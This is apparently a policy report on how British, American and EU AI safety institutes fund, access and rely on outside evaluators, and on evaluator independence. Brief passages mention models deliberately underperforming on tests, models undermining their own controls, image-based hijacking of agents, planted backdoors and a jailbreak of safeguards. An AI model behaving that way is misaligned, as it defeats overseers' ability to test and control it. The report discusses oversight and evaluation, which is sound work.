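### From a proposal to a published report

In October 2024, AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited proposals on subjects including AI-generated misinformation. One of the 20 grants went to Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for a proposal to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder.

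In February 2026, the Turing Institute's security research centre published a report on AI disinformation after crises such as terror attacks. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, the report argued that the government's crisis plans can't cope with the speed and scale of such campaigns, and called for clear protocols for how officials should respond. The report is very probably a result of the grant, because the subject, institution and timing all match and Stockwell works at the centre, but neither the funder nor the researchers are known to have confirmed this.

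It is also unclear whether UK AISI used the report. The report's main recommendation is about how government should respond to emergencies, which is more useful to departments that manage crises than to an institute that tests models. Some officials have at least taken an interest in the subject. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* describes a discussion of AI and disinformation at the British Embassy in Warsaw and quotes Stockwell on deepfakes.

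A second project is even harder to trace. Adel Bibi and two colleagues at Oxford won a Systemic grant to study the safety of AI agents that operate computers. In *MIP against Agent* (2025), a paper on how images can hijack such agents, Bibi acknowledges a "UK AISI Fast Grant". The paper fits the subject of the Systemic grant, but the acknowledged grant has a different name. The paper also first appeared in March 2025, when the Systemic projects could barely have started, so the money may have come from an earlier award.

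One unused report would not show that the programme had failed. Suppose each of the 20 projects independently had a 10% chance of producing something the institute would use. The institute could then expect two useful results, with an 88% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Each useful result would cost about £2 million on average, which might be a good price for a new way of protecting a hospital but too much for another literature review.

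Someone has to keep count to find out whether the real figure is closer to 10% or 1%. AISI already checks a final report from each Alignment Project grantee, and it could publish a short summary of each report that notes who has used the work.

### Who chooses when AI developers pay

AI developers pay for part of the Alignment Project. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, were among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. UK AISI's announcement of the awards did not include figures for the other companies. UK AISI tests models from some of these companies, so it matters whether their funding gives them any influence.

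OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its grant does not influence the selection process and only allows more of the already vetted projects to be funded. This is fairly believable because AISI had published its research questions in July 2025 and closed applications in September, and the grant came too late to shape either.

The programme's written rules are looser than OpenAI's promise. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. But its guidance allows every funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions, with no exception for AI developers. Neither the guidance nor the announcement of the awards makes clear whether Anthropic or Amazon reviewed or scored any applications. AISI also did not name the members of the selection board in these documents.

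A funder's influence depends on which funding decisions its score can change. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects, and the other funders pay for 48. If the 12 are the next best on the institute's list, OpenAI has no influence over the selection. But if a company in OpenAI's position could pick any 12 of the 53 remaining shortlisted projects, it would choose a fifth of the programme. It might in good faith prefer the projects most useful to its own engineers, and researchers whose work could embarrass it would have to find money elsewhere.

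Companies could also influence the choice of topics. The programme's AISI website lists expert advisers who guide its direction and research focus. One, Sydney Levine, is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Most of the others are academics with no obvious reason to favour a company. The field is so small that the programme would be short of good advisers if it excluded everyone with a link to industry.

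Conflicts of interest can also involve nonprofits. Yoshua Bengio is an adviser too, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the grants. It is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. There is no evidence that Bengio had any say in the award, and the project may well have deserved it. But in cases like this, outsiders need to know who made the decision and who recused themselves.

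More generally, the institute might go easy on companies that fund its programmes. OpenAI's contribution equals about 8% of UK AISI's annual funding of £66 million, and it goes to researchers, so the institute doesn't need it to pay its staff. But an institute that hopes for another contribution has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor.

The companies could instead have given to their industry's own AI Safety Fund, which gave 11 grantees more than $5 million in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The public is probably better off if they give to a government programme, provided that the government chooses the grantees. AISI could remove most of the doubt about who chooses by barring AI developers from scoring applications, naming the selection board and publishing which funder paid for which project.

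### What small grants can pay for

A grant of £200,000 pays for roughly two researchers for a year. It would not have covered the €328,000 (about £280,000) cost of volunteers in the earlier example of a laboratory uplift study. Academics who depend on grants of this size may therefore avoid the large experiments from which an institute would learn most.

The Alignment Project partly answers this objection by offering grants of up to £1 million and help with computing. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Shared equally among 60 projects, the credits would come to about £83,000 each, useful for experiments on small models but far too little to train a leading one.

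OpenAI argues that the leading companies are better placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but that independent researchers are at no such disadvantage in conceptual and theoretical work. This view suits the company because it leaves experiments on its models to its own staff, but it is probably right about theory. Theorists such as Bergemann and Morris mostly need time and good colleagues, and more computing power would not help them much.

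When an institute needs a large experiment, it will usually know its requirements well enough to write a contract, as DSIT did when it paid Prolific to supply thousands of study participants. It can first award a small grant to find out whether the experiment is worth doing.

### Keeping what the researchers learn

When a grant ends, the researchers keep most of the expertise. They publish what worked, but rarely everything that failed. A government that relied only on grants could fund a field for years without employing anyone who could apply its findings to a new model.

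The research sponsors are the best protection against this, because they can ask about the failures as well as the results. If a sponsor spends one day a month on each of the 60 projects, the institute needs about three full-time specialists. UK AISI can probably spare three of its more than 100 technical staff. This would be much harder for CAISSI, which was not hiring in September 2026.

Grants may also help an institute recruit later. A mathematician who has spent a year working on an alignment problem and speaking monthly with someone at the institute is a better candidate for a job there than one who has never thought about the problem. If the mathematician stays at a university, the institute has another person who could review a contractor's work.

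The number of applications is some evidence against the expertise-gap premise, because it shows that researchers at hundreds of institutions were willing to work on a government's questions. UK AISI also had people who could help them improve their plans. Hadfield and Clark's argument about incentives is harder to answer with grants. Grants can pay outsiders to develop the tests and thresholds a regulator needs, but the Alignment Project's main questions were about how to build and control safer systems, not how safe a system must be before a company may release it.

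## Working with partners through unpaid agreements

An institute can buy tests and ideas through contracts and grants, but it still needs a model to test. Anyone can pay to use a model that is on sale. For an unreleased model, or a version without the usual safeguards, the British and American institutes have to ask the developer, because neither has the legal power over access that the EU gained in August 2026. They usually arrange this access through unpaid agreements.

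### What each side gives

The developer typically provides access to its models, information about how they work, and some of its engineers' time. The institute provides testers, methods and sometimes knowledge that a company cannot get by hiring people, such as what intelligence agencies know about hostile hackers. The company may learn about a flaw before criminals do, and the institute learns about upcoming AI developments in advance.

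Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the British and American institutes and the agencies they work with. This contradicts the expertise-gap premise. A company announcing a partnership has a reason to flatter its partners, but the claim is believable for classified knowledge. It is much less believable for machine learning.

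Unpaid agreements leave out most of what makes a contract enforceable. An institute can refuse to pay a contracted evaluator that fails to deliver, but if a developer sends its model a week late, or sends a weaker version than the one it plans to release, the institute can usually only complain. The institute may also have to keep its findings private.

### The American agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest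 safety improvements to the companies.

NIST did not say that the companies had to follow these suggestions or delay a release, and it did not promise to publish the results. However, the two institutes released a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November, so the agreements allowed some publication.

The American centre signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these build on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The emphasis had moved from safety in general to national security, and the agreements were also meant to help the government understand how American AI compares with that of other countries.

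Developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none at all. Suppose a normal model answers 5 of 100 questions about making nerve agents, and a version of it without safeguards answers 80. Comparing the two shows the centre that the low score comes from the safeguards rather than from a lack of chemical knowledge, so the public's protection depends on them. The centre also needs the normal version to test how easily a user could get around the safeguards.

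The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use questions based on secret intelligence. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the centre convenes from several agencies. This gives a centre with a small budget a cheap way to use specialists such as nuclear scientists, although their own agencies may want them back at busy times.

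By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The total seems to include tests done after release, so it does not show how often a developer had a chance to fix a problem before release. It is also not comparable with UK AISI's figure of more than 30, which counts models rather than evaluations, because an institute can evaluate the same model several times.

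Microsoft announced agreements with the American centre and UK AISI together. It is developing shared datasets and procedures with the American centre for provoking unexpected behaviour and misuse. Its research with UK AISI covers how to test dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Two agreements create more work for Microsoft's engineers, but one institute may notice something that the other misses.

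### How voluntary the agreements still are

The executive order of June 2026 added a second route for testing, only for models with advanced cyber abilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can help choose those partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, according to the White House text.

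Companies and officials had argued about the length of this period. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The final version added the commerce secretary, whose department houses the American centre, to the list of officials to consult. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the new assessments may build on the centre's existing work.

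Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. A White House official called the ban "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had demonstrated.

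The government partly relaxed the ban on 26 June and lifted it a few days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration had reportedly approved the launch.

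The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* had argued much the same in June 2026.

The evidence for this view is strong but indirect. Anthropic had signed a testing agreement in 2024, and the government acted against models that the company had already released. The government is not known to have punished a developer simply for refusing a test before release. But the official presented the ban as a response to a lack of cooperation, and other developers will have noticed. Refusing a request is still legal but riskier than it was in 2024.

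This pressure could lead developers to give the American centre more models to test but speak less openly about them. A developer that found a worrying ability in its model might once have asked the centre for help. Now it has to consider that the finding could keep the model off the market. UK AISI cannot ban anything, so developers may be more open with it.

The government finalised its framework for these tests in August without publishing it or disclosing the metrics or starting date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American companies could find it hard to keep their promises to UK AISI.

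### How much access evaluators get

Two evaluators can both say they had "access" to a model when one could only type questions and the other could retrain it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore propose three levels of access. Each level combines what an evaluator can do with the model, what information the developer supplies, and how long the evaluation lasts. The table gives each level's main features and security risks.

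| Level | Use of the model | Information from the developer | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | Ask questions, read the model's reasoning, try versions without safety training, switch filters off | Standing instructions to the model, list of safeguards, outline of training topics | Copying the model's abilities by training another on its answers; leaking ways around safeguards |
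| 2. Grey-box | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also how the developer ran its own tests | Working out details of the model's design; misusing a retrained version |
| 3. White-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | Stealing the weights; planting hidden behaviour; leaking trade secrets |

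The second level helps testers detect unlikely answers. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question. A black-box tester who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A grey-box tester can ask once and read the answer's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. Here it would be about −3.9, which converts back to 2% (e⁻³·⁹ ≈ 0.02). This method works less well for long answers, because there are too many correct ways to word them.

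Retraining can also reveal abilities the model normally hides. At the third level, testers can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator having this level of access to a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. The evidence that looking inside a model works comes from open models.

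Time is often the tightest limit on testing. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The 30 days in the American order include about 21 working days, which would meet the European standard if developers allowed the full period.

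Voluntary agreements have sometimes provided more than the first level of access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters and explained how the filters worked and where they were weak. Charnock and colleagues think developers could safely offer the whole second level now.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks in more detail for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The researchers consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access would help someone steal, alter or misuse a model. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how much access outsiders get, but the researchers argue against blanket restrictions. They left out access by government regulators, so the ratings apply better to an institute's contractors and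 partners than to the institute itself.

They considered the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden instruction that triggers harmful behaviour later. They rated asking the model questions among the least risky kinds overall, but high-risk for helping people find ways around safeguards. Accounts were a problem at every level of access, because a thief might steal a password or a developer might forget to close an account when the evaluation ends.

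Some of these risks have already caused harm. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer can avoid this danger by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving evaluators access, even white-box access, through an interface or at its offices.

Other precautions protect one side but put the other at risk. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log and review evaluators' sessions, which would help detect theft but would also reveal the institute's secret questions to the developer.

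### Testing without sharing secrets

In March 2026, the American centre agreed to work on this problem with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes free software for analysing data that its owners cannot share. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the aim is to allow rigorous tests even when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. The agreement is a CRADA, a cooperative research agreement under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner.

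Suppose the centre has 500 secret questions about viruses and a developer has a secret model. If the centre sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer could train its next model on them, which would spoil the test. If the developer sends the model's weights to the centre, someone might steal them from it.

The project will use OpenMined's PySyft software, though NIST has not explained the exact set-up. PySyft normally lets a researcher analyse data without receiving it. The researcher writes a program using made-up data, and the data's owner reads the program, runs it on the real data, and returns the result. The centre could use this method to test a model without receiving its weights, by having the developer run the test and return only the score.

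But the developer would still have the questions. Hiding both sides' secrets requires something more, such as a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. A test in an enclave could work like this:

1. The centre and the developer agree on a program and on what it may reveal.
2. The computer produces a cryptographic proof that the enclave is running exactly that program.
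3. Both sides check the proof. The developer then sends in its encrypted weights, and the centre its encrypted questions.
4. The program asks the questions, marks the answers, and releases only the agreed result, such as 310 correct answers out of 500.

The developer could still cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it plans to sell. To prevent this, the program could also release a digital fingerprint of the weights, which the centre would need some way to compare with the model on sale. Red-teamers also need more than a score, because they have to read each answer before deciding what to try next. The method is therefore best for fixed tests whose answers a program can mark.

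Charnock and colleagues add that these tools probably need to become faster on large computations and easier to run before evaluators can rely on them widely. Secure enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at once. The first uses may be less dramatic than testing for biological weapons, since NIST's example is measuring how AI affects workers' productivity.

### Scale AI and the test that developers could keep private

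In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator that could test models on its behalf. Scale is a San Francisco company that mainly sells training data to AI developers. Until then, the institute had tested only large companies' models. Developers of any size could now have Scale test a model once and share the result with government institutes around the world, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

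Scale's research laboratory and the institute were to write the tests together. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are useful to measure but are not what worries governments most. Scale argued that without outside testing, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure at great cost and would probably still fail to meet demand. This argument is close to the expertise-gap premise, and Scale would benefit if governments believed it. UK AISI had already built much of the infrastructure that Scale said would be too costly.

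Neither Scale nor FedScoop said who would pay for the testing. Developers seem most likely, since Scale would have been serving them, but Scale might have worked for free to win other business. If developers paid, the scheme would have been a little like a regulatory market, except that nobody had to take the test or act on the result.

Scale and the developer would see the test results, but the institute would see them only if the developer agreed. If ten developers took the test and the three that did badly kept their results private, the institute would see only the seven good results. The institute planned to use the data to inform standards and policy, but data selected this way could easily mislead it.

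Scale already had a conflict of interest, because it sold training data to companies whose models it might test. The conflict got worse in June 2025, when Meta, an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale for more than $14 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta, according to the encyclopedia article *Scale AI*.

After Meta bought nearly half of Scale, Scale could no longer reasonably claim to be independent of the industry. It had a financial reason to rate Meta's models generously and its competitors' harshly, and those competitors might hesitate to show it unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers can unintentionally pass on what they have learned. There is no evidence that Scale favoured Meta or leaked anything, and no public sign that the American centre changed its terms after the sale.

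The testing scheme may never have operated. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026) called the partnership a success but named no developer that had used it. The company also wrote that the US government still had no "standing, independent evaluation capability", and complained that developers controlled what they disclosed, although its own scheme had given them that control.

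Scale was arguing for a larger role for outside evaluators, so it had good reason to mention a widely used testing service if one existed. Most likely, few or no developers took the test, though some may have done so confidentially.

The partnership continued in another form and in 2026 produced its first published test, DualChem, which covers chemistry. Scale now proposes that government choose the risks and receive the findings, while evaluators build and run the tests. This arrangement is better than the 2025 one because a developer could not hide a bad result.

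Scale also signed a memorandum with South Korea's institute in October 2025, four months after Meta's investment. Scale AI (2025) said the two would share data, attack models to find their weaknesses, and develop new tests together. They would also work on policy, including how South Korea implements the AI Basic Act, its main AI law. The joint research may well be useful to the institute, but Scale's advice on the law deserves more caution, because Meta owns almost half of Scale and has an interest in how strictly governments regulate AI.

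## Checking that outside evaluators are independent

Meta's purchase of almost half of Scale created an obvious conflict of interest. Most ties between evaluators and AI developers are weaker and harder to see, and an institute needs to know about them to decide how far to trust an evaluator's report.

### How ties can bend a finding

Developers pay some evaluators directly. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results, but testers may still hope that a favorable report will win them another contract.

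Suppose a developer pays an evaluator £200,000 a year, and a government institute offers the same evaluator £150,000 for one report on that developer's model. If a harsh report makes the evaluator 20 percentage points more likely to lose the developer's business for the next five years, the report costs it £200,000 on average (0.2 × 5 × £200,000), which is more than the institute pays. The evaluator can protect its income without lying, by stopping its tests a few days early or calling a worrying result inconclusive.

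An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still need their models. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it makes significant use of free access to their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An organisation that studies unreleased models has much less to publish if developers stop supplying them. A developer could therefore put pressure on an evaluator without threatening it, by responding slowly to its next request.

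Job moves and marriages can also link evaluators to developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. METR also examined OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face incident, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

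Former employees of a developer may trust their old colleagues too readily, and evaluators who want a job there may avoid making enemies. But former employees also know which of the developer's internal tests are weak. An institute that refused to use them would lose some of the best people available.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this admission and argues that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. The comparison is fair, but accountancy is a far larger profession and can easily replace an auditor who has a conflict of interest.

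Donors can also tie an evaluator to a developer. A foundation that funds an evaluator might own shares in a developer whose models the evaluator tests, so a damaging report could cost the foundation money. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which removes the most direct ties. But an evaluator with such a policy may still not know what its donors have invested in.

Some ties instead give evaluators a reason to overstate risks. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator whose donors share this worry might find it easier to raise money after an alarming report. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, also offers a tool for monitoring AI agents, so it could gain customers if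 more people feared scheming.

An institute should consider which way an evaluator's ties might bias its report. A finding that a model is dangerous is more convincing when it comes from the developer's regular contractor, but if that contractor finds no danger, the institute has a reason to repeat some of the tests.

### Who works for whom

The table below lists seven evaluators with the government institutes and developers they have worked with. "None found" does not rule out confidential work.

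| Evaluator | Government institutes | Developers and industry |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | CAISSI; EU AI Office | OpenAI, Anthropic, and the industry's AI Safety Fund |
| SaferAI | UK AISI; EU AI Office | None found |
| METR | EU AI Office; UK AISI, as funder and partner | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, without payment |
| FAR.AI | EU AI Office | None found |
| EquiStamp | EU AI Office | None found |
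| Nemesys Insights | EU AI Office | None found |
| Apollo Research | None found | OpenAI and Anthropic |

METR says on its website that it has a contract to help the AI Office assess loss-of-control risks, so it was almost certainly among the winners of the loss-of-control lot in the EU tender. The contract brings in only a small part of METR's income. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, while the whole lot is worth at most €1.8 million over three years. METR can therefore afford to lose a client more easily than a small company could.

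SecureBio has the most varied ties, including money from the industry's AI Safety Fund. The average grant in one of the fund's rounds was about $450,000, more than NIST's order with SecureBio. A shared fund is probably safer than a direct payment because a single developer would find it harder to punish a grantee, though the grantee still knows the money comes from the industry.

The overlap suggests that few organisations specialise in the most dangerous abilities of AI models. Three of the seven have ties to more than one government institute, and SecureBio and METR also work with developers. The table makes the overlap look somewhat larger than it is, because it leaves out many evaluators that have only one known client. Eighteen suppliers competed for DSIT's largest contract for cyber and autonomy research, and NIST chose Battelle and Deloitte alongside SecureBio. The consultancy Accenture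 now evaluates Anthropic's models, and the defence contractor Booz Allen tests AI systems for its clients. Many companies are willing to test software, but there is a shortage of people who can judge a virology experiment or a scheming model.

Sharing an evaluator can cause problems even if nobody is biased. For example, if any one evaluator has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular way to misuse a model, two institutes that hire different evaluators have a 4% chance of both overlooking it, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. If both institutes hire the same evaluator and it uses the same method, the chance stays at 20%. The institutes may then take their matching results as confirmation, even though both results reflect the same evaluator's opinion.

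None of this shows that the evaluators' findings are biased. To find out, an institute would need to ask tied and untied evaluators to test the same models without seeing each other's results. If only chance were involved, the tied evaluator would give the lower risk rating for nine or more of ten models only about 1% of the time. A difference in skill or method could also produce that result, so the institute would have to read the transcripts as well. No institute is known to have run such a comparison, and it would be expensive.

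Institutes can ask evaluators for a list of their clients. Governments usually publish their contracts, but developers rarely do. OpenAI published excerpts in 2025 from its agreements with outside testers, which made their own terms confidential. An institute could refuse to hire an evaluator that can't disclose its clients, roughly what each one pays, and whether any of them can stop it from publishing. Evaluators would then have a reason to negotiate agreements with developers that allow these disclosures.

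### What Article 3 requires

The EU's written rules on independence, in Article 3 of the regulation the European Commission adopted in July 2026, apply to independent experts but not to support contractors such as the winners of the safety tender. Yet those contractors' tests and thresholds may influence which models the Commission investigates.

Before it relies on an expert, the Commission must take these things into account:

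- whether the expert and an AI developer share owners, governance, managers, staff or resources
- whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before
- whether the expert has had contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other developer, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

The regulation does not specify whether earlier work for the Commission should count for or against an expert. Such work might show that the expert is reliable, or that the expert has come to depend on these appointments. The regulation also leaves unclear whether free use of a developer's models counts as sharing "resources", a question that matters a lot for an organisation like METR.

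Every expert must make a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment. The developer can send the Commission its objections to the expert, with reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. It may also do so if the developer's objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This is a high bar, presumably to stop developers from delaying evaluations with weak complaints. (The regulation cites the wrong paragraph for these objections, probably by mistake, but a developer's lawyers might still make something of it.)

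Suppose a small company finished a red-teaming contract for a developer eight months ago and earned €200,000 from it, a fifth of the company's income that year. The Commission now wants to appoint the company to evaluate the same developer's next model.

The contract is inside the 12-month period, so the Commission has to consider it, but it doesn't have to reject the company. If the old work was about cyberattacks and the new evaluation is about biology, the Commission might reasonably go ahead. It should be much more reluctant if the company would be testing the same safeguards again, because a company that finds a serious flaw could have to admit that it missed the flaw the first time. Waiting another four months would not necessarily solve the problem, since the regulation requires the Commission to look back "at least" 12 months and allows it to look further.

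The developer's right to object would probably not help, because a developer is unlikely to complain about a friendly evaluator. It would have good reason to object if the evaluator had worked for a rival instead.

### The Future of Life Institute's objections

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, argued in April 2026 that the draft rules were weaker than the rules of other EU agencies that protect public health and safety (Uuk 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

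The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Its rules also cover consulting and strategic advice, even without a contract or a fee. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over the previous five years, including investments and research funding. Both agencies publish the declarations. The draft AI rules dealt mainly with ownership, management, staff, resources and formal contracts, so they might not cover a research grant, free computing or a seat on an advisory board.

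But Uuk also accepted that AI evaluation is a newer and smaller field than medicine, and that strict rules could leave the Commission with too few experts. The institute wanted no restrictions based on experts' past until 2 August 2028, so that people could move straight from an AI developer to an evaluator's job. After that, the Commission would automatically exclude experts who had a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months. It would consider ties between 12 and 36 months old only if they were with the developer under evaluation, and could still appoint an expert who had them.

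The final regulation met some of the institute's requests, though the Commission may have had other reasons for its choices.

| Request | Final text of Article 3 |
|---|---|
| Experts must declare their interests | Yes |
| Declarations must be public and cover three years | No mention of either |
| No current ties to any developer during the appointment | Partly: experts must "remain independent", but Article 3 does not ban particular ties |
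| Consider research funding, computing access and advisory roles | Not by name, though "resources" may cover some of them |
| The Commission must remove an expert whose independence is compromised | Partly: it may do so |
| Leniency about past ties until August 2028, then fixed exclusions | No: the same flexible test applies throughout |
| A 12-month wait before an expert can join a developer | No |

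It is less clear whether Article 3 covers family interests. The institute wanted experts to declare close relatives' interests, as members of the Act's scientific panel must. Article 3 uses the panel's form of declaration, so it may require the same.

Under the institute's plan, the invented company's contract from eight months earlier would not have disqualified it before August 2028 if it had no other ties to developers, but probably would have after that. The medicines agency's approach would have been stricter still.

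The institute's leniency would have helped individuals leaving industry more than established evaluators, because its ban on current ties had no grace period and covered computing access as well as contracts. METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research would probably have had to stop working with developers to qualify, although they are among the organisations with the most experience of unreleased models. The Commission's flexible test lets it use them, which is probably right while the field is so small. But outsiders have to trust the Commission's judgement, because they can't check it without published declarations.

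The lack of a rule on later employment is harder to defend. An expert who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient, and a declaration of past interests would not reveal it. A 12-month wait before joining a developer would weaken that reason, and unlike a ban on past ties, it would not exclude anyone for work they had already done. It might deter some people who plan to return to industry, but the Commission could pay them for part of the wait.

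### Evaluators inside the companies

The same evaluators recently began working inside AI developers. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

Anthropic started with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions, only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how the models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам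 зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news story that quotes the company.

Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR is in Anthropic's offices by invitation, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has there.

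OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The principles for outside assessors that OpenAI announced in September already included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

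A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that the company's evidence of safety is weak, because readers can't use that knowledge to attack anyone. If OpenAI released a model during the delay, people would start using it before they learned that the evidence of its safety was weak.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo people to work at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz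 quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

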